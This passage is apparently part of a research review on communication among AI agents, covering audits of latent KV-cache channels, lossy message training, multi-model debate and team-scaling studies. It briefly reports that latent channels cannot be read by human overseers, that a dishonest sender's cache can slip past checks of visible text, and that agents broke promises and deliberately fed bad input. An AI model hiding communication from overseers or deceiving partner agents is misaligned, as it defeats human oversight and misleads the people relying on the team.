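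The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict a partner's action almost as well from the payoffs alone. Similarly, in the two-door game, an accurate report didn't improve the choice of a receiver whose own signal was equally good.

To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues keep the receiver's situation fixed, change only the message, and see whether the action changes. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is in essence the average over many games of

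Σ_m Σ_a p(m) p(a | o, m) log [ p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ]

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m in that game, and p(a | o, m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after observing o and receiving m. p(a | o) is the second probability averaged over the possible messages. If the receiver ignores messages, the measure is zero. If it gets two messages equally often and always takes one action after the first message and a different action after the second, the measure is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the payoff games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the 2×2 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games.

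Changing the message while keeping the rest of the situation fixed can reveal an effect that a simple count of messages and actions misses. In the parity game that illustrated DIAL, a receiver that plays perfectly chooses 0 and 1 equally often after either message, so the count shows no connection. But when the receiver's own bit is fixed, changing the message always reverses its action.

Switching off a trained channel is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input, such as a message of zeros, even if the real messages gave it no information. This may also explain why NDQ's win rate collapsed when Wang and colleagues cut every message, although NDQ's agents had at least become familiar with entries near zero during training. It is fairer to compare a team trained with the channel to one trained without it. If the team with the channel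 earns a higher reward, Lowe and colleagues accept this as sufficient evidence that its agents use the channel. C2C's results suggest more caution with language models, because a receiver can perform better with a channel that gives it no new knowledge.

### Passing internal state instead of words

Systems that pass internal state have made this problem more pressing, because nobody can read their messages. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token. The model uses these to process later tokens, much as TarMAC's receivers use signatures and values. It stores both in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to process the text again. An agent can send this cache to another agent instead of writing a message.

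In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built LatentMAS, a team of this kind made from copies of one model. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver produces text. Each of the other three repeatedly takes the vector from its last layer, converts it into the form of an input token with a fixed matrix, and feeds it back in. After perhaps 40 such steps, it passes the cache from all its layers to the next agent, which places this cache in front of its own. *SkillMem* (2026) uses the same relay as its base.

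This saves time because a model has to generate text one token at a time. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, a text-based team of Qwen3-8B models produced 45,088 tokens per run and LatentMAS produced 8,699. Both solved 53.3% of the problems. Zou and colleagues report that, across nine tests, LatentMAS was about four times as fast as text-based teams. On average, it scored 2.8% higher than sequential text-based teams and 4.6% higher than hierarchical ones.

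C2C connects two different models that read the same question. A trained network called a fuser converts the sender's cache and adds it to the receiver's, and a gate for each layer turns this addition on or off. With two small models, answering a question took 1.6 seconds when the sender wrote its analysis as text and 0.45 seconds with C2C. Writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

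KVComm sends the cache from only some layers, chosen largely by how strongly the receiver attends to them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, sent the cache from only one layer. This cut the data transferred by a factor of 28 to 36 compared with LatentMAS and raised accuracy by up to 23.3 percentage points. So a more complete copy of the sender's state is not always more useful to the receiver.

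One of the two main drawbacks that come with these savings is limited compatibility. In LatentMAS, all agents have to be copies of the same model, while C2C needs a trained fuser to connect different models. Even identical copies may fail. In a trial of LatentMAS with Llama-3.2-3B, all 100 outputs were repeated fragments of text.

The other drawback is that people can't read the messages. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that turns the internal steps into text, but a readable translation doesn't prove that the receiver acted on the same content. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) recommends text when people need to oversee the agents or when different organisations' systems have to work together.

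Supporters of these channels often cite their capacity, which does not show how much of it agents use. Liu estimates that a token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while the vector behind it has room for more than 40,000. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) found that the type of task and the sender's role could be recovered almost perfectly from such vectors, but that most of the available space went unused. This is evidence of signalling, but it does not show whether the receiver uses the information.

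### Giving the receiver the wrong cache

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (August 2026) applied the intervention test to LatentMAS, C2C and KVComm. They replaced only the cache that reached the receiver. The most important replacement was the cache from another question in the same batch. This is a real cache from the same sender, so any loss of accuracy must come from its belonging to the wrong question. They also tried a cache of zeros and, with LatentMAS, a cache of random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real one.

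In one set of tests, the sender read four invented facts that the receiver couldn't know, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw one of the signal words and had to choose which of four names it belonged to, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As an additional control, the sender sometimes read facts in the same format that didn't answer the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the receiver, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

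| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| Another question's cache | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| A cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| A cache of zeros | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |
| The facts as text | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly. When given another question's cache, its receiver scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it relied on the facts it received. About 64% of its answers were correct for the other question's facts, compared with 21% to 23% when the facts were irrelevant. Scores could also fall below 25% because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong.

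The result held for five models from three families, and also when the facts came in short paragraphs. The cache lost information for the weakest model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which answered 84% to 86% of questions correctly with the right cache but almost all of them when it got the facts as text.

KVComm passed on some of the facts. It scored 9 points higher with the cache from the right question than with one from another question, while LatentMAS scored 89 points higher. The test favored KVComm in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues chose its 11 layers (out of 36) using examples of the same task.

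C2C showed no sign of passing on the facts. Its receiver did much worse with zeros than with a real cache, so the channel clearly affected it, but whose cache it received made no detectable difference. The result was the same when the facts came in paragraphs. However, C2C's fuser learns from cases in which both models have read the same text, so its training didn't include passing on a fact that only the sender had seen. Cheng and colleagues tested one released pair of models and don't claim that C2C's published gains are false.

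### When the receiver can manage alone

When Cheng and colleagues also put the facts in the receiver's prompt, the right cache no longer helped. LatentMAS answered every question correctly whether its cache was right, irrelevant or from another question. Scores of 100% could hide a small effect, but results on ordinary benchmarks support the same conclusion.

They ran LatentMAS on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Here the sender reads the same question as the receiver and has no private facts. The table shows accuracy in percent over five runs of 500 questions.

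| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's | Zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Giving the receiver the cache for its own question, rather than another question's, detectably improved accuracy in only one case, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, by 1.5 points. On science questions, Qwen3-4B did 7 points worse with any real cache than with none. Random caches reduced accuracy to below 2% in every case, so the cache certainly affected the receiver's answers.

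Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that any difference is small, so Cheng and colleagues decided in advance what size of difference they would try to rule out. They chose 2.8 percentage points, based on the average gain that Zou and colleagues reported over sequential text-based teams. For all five rows and two further tests with Qwen3-14B, they could rule out a difference of that size in either direction. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no advantage but couldn't rule one out.

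Neither memorisation nor chance matches between answers seems likely to explain the small differences. The GSM8K questions came from a training set that the models may have memorised, but a repeat on the official test questions gave much the same result. Another question's cache might have contained the right answer by chance, but on GSM8K the two questions' answers matched in only 7 of 500 cases.

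Results on MedQA show why the choice of control matters. Replacing the cache with another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the receiver made little use of content specific to the question. Replacing it with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, which on its own would look like strong evidence that the receiver used the content. The 14.3-point difference between the two controls has two parts. The receiver scored 3.7 points lower with zeros than with no cache, so the zeros themselves did some damage. It scored 10.6 points higher with another question's cache than with no cache.

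Part of that benefit probably came from formatting. Without a cache, the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among readable answers, the receiver was right 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with one. The unreadable answers may have come from harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver's reasoning worse. But these results give little reason to credit the 10.6 points to shared medical reasoning.

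Some of the gain that LatentMAS shows over a single model may come from the solver's prompt. Zou and colleagues report 81.1% for a single Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and 93.8% for LatentMAS, but in the audit the receiver reached 93.0% with no cache. The questions and prompts differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### A smaller audit of harder problems

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), published a month earlier, is a similar audit of LatentMAS. It splits the cache's total effect, in percentage points, into the effect of a cache from another question and the additional effect of using the cache from the correct question.

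| Test | Model | Total effect | Another question's cache | Extra from the right cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

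In the first row, the total is near zero because two opposite effects nearly cancel. Receiving any cache made the smaller model worse at GSM8K, but receiving the cache for the question being asked made up most of the loss. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, more than half of each gain remained when the model received another question's cache.

The extra 6.67 points for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 are the best sign in either audit that the right cache can help on an ordinary benchmark. Harder problems leave more for a partner to contribute, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test MATH-500. But Zhang and Emu tested only 60 problems in a single run, and their 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 12.5 points.

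In another comparison, the receiver produced the cache itself, with the same amount of computation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher with the sender's cache than with its own, which Zhang and Emu interpret as the value of a separate agent. However, a cache the sender had produced for a different problem also beat the receiver's own, by about 8 points, so most of the advantage can't come from what the sender had worked out about the problem. The test used 40 problems, so 8 points is a difference of about three correct answers.

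Zou and colleagues' evidence about the cache's content is compatible with both audits. They prove that a receiver with the sender's cache produces the same output as one that gets the sender's outputs directly as input. So nothing is lost in the transfer, as the private-fact tests confirm, but the proof doesn't establish that the receiver needs what arrives. Zou and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when they replaced the cache with text, but this could be because the text was shortened. As Cheng and colleagues point out, it contained only the last 128 tokens, and this version scored 85.5% on GSM8K, while a team that exchanged full text scored 92.3%.

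### A test procedure

A designer can combine these methods to test a channel, whether it carries learned symbols, text or caches.

1. Build a small version of the task in which the receiver needs a fact that only the sender has. Give the receiver that fact directly to check that it can use it, then send it through the channel.
2. Run the real task with the right message and with a message from another attempt. The two messages should have the same length and format, and everything else should stay the same.
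3. Add a team that has never had the channel. If the agents learn, train this team from scratch. Give it as much computation as the other team, for example by letting the receiver write a message to itself.
4. Decide in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter, and collect enough data to detect it. At around 90% accuracy, the difference between two sets of 40 questions is uncertain by about 13 points either way. With 500 questions in each set it is uncertain by 3.7 points, and with 2,500 by 1.7. Using the same questions in both sets usually narrows these ranges.
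5. Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
6. If the scores are the same, change the message in individual situations and check whether the receiver's action changes. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

If the private fact doesn't get through, the designer has to repair the channel before the other results mean much. If it gets through but the right message makes no difference on the real task, the receiver probably has the information already or can work it out. The channel may still be worth keeping if it is faster than text, but a single agent may do as well. If any message helps as much as the right one, the designer can try saving one message and reusing it instead of running the sender.

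## When does communication make a team worse?

Communication can leave a team worse off than having no channel at all. Messages may arrive damaged or late, or their content may be wrong. Writing and reading them takes computation that agents could have spent on the task, and agents that succeed alone may still work badly together. Sharing can also do harm more slowly. A group that pools all its results may stop exploring too soon, and a wrong lesson in a shared store may mislead later agents.

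### Agents trained on a perfect channel

The survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2025) points out that most methods assume instant, reliable messages and unlimited bandwidth. Agents that train under these conditions learn to depend on messages and never practise acting without them.

The survey describes three faults that researchers simulate: lost messages, random noise, and messages added together so that the receiver gets only their sum. If two cars report speeds of 10 and 30, the receiver gets 40 and can't tell who sent what. A lost message can also look like a real one. If agents report the distance to the nearest obstacle and the receiver's software fills gaps with zeros, every lost message looks like an imminent collision. Late messages mislead because they describe a situation that has since changed. A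 car travelling at 15 metres per second is 7.5 metres from its reported position after half a second.

One remedy is for each receiver to keep the last message from every teammate. In temporal message control, a method from 2020, an agent broadcasts only if its message has changed by more than a threshold or if it has been silent for a set number of steps. Receivers reuse the stored message until it expires. This saves bandwidth and covers short gaps in communication, but a receiver can't tell whether a silent teammate has nothing new to report or its latest message was lost.

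Another remedy, ADMAC, gives each message a reliability weight. An agent adds up its preferences for each action,

v = v_own + Σ_j w_j v_j

where v_own comes from its own observations, v_j is the change that teammate j's message suggests, and w_j is a learned weight between 0 and 1. A standard formula (softmax) then turns the preferences into probabilities. Suppose a car's own preferences are 1 for braking and 0 for driving on, and a false message adds 4 to driving on. With a weight of 1, the car brakes with a probability of only 5%. With a weight of 0.1, the probability is 65%. However, the agent has to judge reliability from what it has seen itself. It can easily reject a message that contradicts its own sensors, but it has little basis for checking a report about something out of sight, which is where messages are most valuable.

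### Practising with a bad connection

Agents can also train on a faulty channel from the start. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), which appeared in December 2025, uses a model of the channel to label each training message as intact or damaged. It then changes the team's reward to

r + Σ [ α ι I_intact − β (1 − ι) I_damaged ]

The sum runs over all pairs of sender and receiver. The number ι is 1 if the link worked and 0 if it failed. I_intact and I_damaged estimate how strongly the receiver's action depends on the message, and α and β are small weights. Agents therefore get more reward when intact messages influence them and less when damaged ones do.

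The paper tests MADDPG with this added reward in small simulated games. The table shows average rewards in two of these games, with a perfect channel and with a channel that loses most messages between distant agents.

| Training | Pursuit, perfect | Pursuit, lossy | Covering landmarks, perfect | Covering landmarks, lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 | 1.5 | −138.7 | −191.9 |
| One message in five dropped at random | 70.3 | 68.7 | −145.4 | −140.9 |
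| Same drops, with the new reward | 134.7 | 138.0 | −129.4 | −128.0 |

In the pursuit game, agents trained on a perfect channel lost almost their whole score when messages stopped arriving. Dropping some messages at random during training was enough to prevent this. The new reward raised the score by a similar amount on both channels, so it seems to improve learning generally but add little robustness. Most of its benefit in pursuit came from the penalty for acting on damaged messages.

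Modeling the channel more accurately can help further. When training used the same pattern of losses as the test, the landmark score with medium losses rose from −127.6 to −98.0.

These results are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 90 around the pursuit score of 134.7. In a fourth game, agents that trained with 80% of messages dropped did slightly better than the new method when message loss was heavy. In pursuit, the scores of agents without communication rose from 5.2 to 71.2 as the channel got worse, and the paper doesn't explain why a channel these agents don't use should affect them.

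### When a wrong answer wins the argument

Messages between language models often arrive intact, so the main danger is their content. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The final answer is the one that most of them give. Debate helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Suppose a team would get 80 of 100 questions right without discussion, and discussion makes 10% of those answers wrong. The team then has to correct eight of the other 20 answers, or 40%, to get back to 80. At the same 10% rate, a team that starts with more right answers has to correct a larger share of its wrong ones.

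*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested teams of three models on common-sense questions, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). It compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, so the only difference was the exchange of reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after debate for four of the ten teams, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

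| Team | Common sense | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B, one Mistral-7B | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across the ten teams and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 21 cases and raised it in nine, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. It lowered every team's score on common-sense questions but raised six of the ten scores in mathematics. A plausible reason is that a model can check a calculation step by step but has less to check in a common-sense answer.

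Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. Wynn and colleagues suggest weighting contributions by each model's expertise and rewarding independent checks, but did not test either idea. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

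*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told which member was the expert, because they compromised between opinions instead of deferring. Larger teams did worse. But compromising also protected teams against members that deliberately gave bad input, so a team that learns to defer to an expert may also become easier to mislead. A team can limit that risk by changing which agents receive each other's messages, as Agent Q-Mix apparently did when one of its agents was faulty.

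*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) found that when teams exchange internal state, checking an agent's visible text can miss a damaged cache, and authentication can detect tampering in transit but not a dishonest sender.

### What conversation costs

If every agent in a team of n can write to every other, the team has n(n − 1) directed links, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. When the agents are language models, every message takes up tokens and context that a single agent could use on the task, so a fair comparison has to give the team and the single agent the same budget.

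Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to do this in 260 configurations, with six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and aimed for an equal number of tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them;
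- in a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the work and checks the results;
- in a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
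|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (a 9.2% gain) and office tasks (a 5.6% gain). In the crafting game, every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent.

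The financial questions divide naturally among agents, with one reading regulatory news, another searching company filings and a third looking at operations before the orchestrator combines their findings. The crafting tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

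Conversation also divides the budget into smaller pieces. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With 4,800 tokens each, that leaves about 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for a team of n agents with

T = 2.72 (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, this predicts 157 turns, or about 31 tokens per turn. Teams that large would need a bigger token budget to do any serious reasoning. More links also brought more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The failure rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

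The token budgets may not have been as equal as the design intended. In the paper's summary, single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents had more than three times as many successes per token. These results can't both be right if the two used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, their losses look even worse, and some of their gain in finance may come from extra computation.

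### How far do errors spread?

In the scaling study's best-known result, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often.

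The highest error amplification figure comes from teams whose agents never talk to each other, so it isn't evidence that conversation spreads errors. The figure is high because nothing checks the agents' outputs before the final step combines them. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other properties of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

### When is a single agent enough?

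Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that. Their stricter tests supported the unsurprising result that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but did not clearly support the result that extra agents help less as single agents succeed more often. The 45% rule did match 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks. Office tasks are an exception, because decentralised teams improved results there even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

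The newest models in the main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Agent Q-Mix outperformed a single model, but that model answered directly, without the team's budget, so the result doesn't show that a team does better when budgets are equal. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer.

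The best team size also varies. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents on web research, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. In tests of software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew. For example, eight agents using 60,000 tokens each would use more in total than three using 100,000 each.

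Using a single agent isn't always possible. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence on teams as mixed and dependent on the task, but notes that a team can divide up material too long for one agent to handle. Privacy rules can also stop any one agent from seeing all the information.

### Good alone, poor together

Some teams fail at tasks their members could do alone, even when they have enough budget. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 32 models and mazes on a 6×6 grid. Two agents each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could choose how to communicate. If the shortest path took eight steps and the agents stopped two steps from the goal, they scored (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

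For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Nearly all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The need to combine the maps can't explain this last drop, since the single agent had to combine them too. The rule that both agents must agree on each move may explain part of it, because a single agent didn't need anyone's agreement.

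Many pairs failed to agree on what their words meant. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and column, but its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Working in pairs especially hurt the performance of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

The order of speaking also mattered. OpenAI's o3, paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. As first speaker, o3 set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing cells, but when it went second it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

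Agents in a larger team also need to find out who is good at what. Choi, Li and colleagues (*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, 2026) asked a model to pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model saw each partner's record so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle within a few rounds on one partner, often the worse one, and stay with it.

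An agent that always chooses the partner with the best record can get stuck with a worse one. Suppose it tries two partners once each, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 probability that the better partner fails and the worse one succeeds. The better partner's record is then 0%, and the worse partner's will always be higher because it has one success, so the agent never returns to the better one. In a test with four different models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B rather than its other two partners in 294 of 297 interactions. Asking models to balance trying new partners against using the best one didn't solve the problem, and when each agent held different documents, it led to worse choices than picking partners at random.

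Choi and colleagues therefore take the choice away from the language model. Their method, MACE, scores each partner by

predicted benefit + α × uncertainty

The prediction uses features such as the partner's past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. Uncertainty is high for partners the agent has rarely consulted in similar situations, so an early failure doesn't permanently rule out a partner. MACE chose better partners and improved results in question answering, mathematics and science. It kept its advantage after learning stopped, and what it had learned transferred to a new set of questions. But while it learns, MACE needs feedback on whether answers are correct, and it receives summaries of every agent's previous answer before choosing a partner.

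Choosing a poor partner is only one way teams fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of language models, grouped into three categories. Kim and colleagues describe these categories as failures of specification (such as unclear instructions), misalignment between agents (such as working at cross purposes), and failures of verification (such as nobody checking the result). More messages won't necessarily fix any of these. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, communication alone did not improve coordination. Agents left out key information, broke promises about what they would do, and failed to anticipate their partners' actions.

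### Failures that better design can remove

Some of these problems have simple remedies. In the maze task, Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. The message closed much of the gap, even though o3 had only its own partial map and so couldn't give the solution. It helped by establishing a coordinate system and a way to describe positions. Bringing o3 in later worked less well, and it could recover less the longer two weak models had exchanged messages.

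The right remedy depends on why agents fail. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks where agents lost nothing by helping a partner and found that more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Explicit protocols improved the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task. Models that understood the task but didn't help cooperated more when given tiny incentives.

Stronger models tend to collaborate better in mazes, with some exceptions, but Davidson and colleagues found that strong models were more likely than medium ones to disagree about strategy or the meaning of terms. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) examines collaboration failures among newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, when they scheduled meetings for up to seven participants. One agent with everybody's information could have solved each case, but separate agents had to agree on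 one of several workable times while keeping earlier commitments.

Other recent agents have cooperated without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two agents each needed the other's intermediate result but did not know that the other existed. They shared a store, which their instructions described as a convenience for their own use. When an agent saw in a list that another agent had written an entry, it read that entry in 213 of 215 cases in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other. Models differed mostly in whether they wrote their results down and whether they checked the store again after their partner had written. An ordinary workflow instruction that did not mention a partner affected whether the agents exchanged results.
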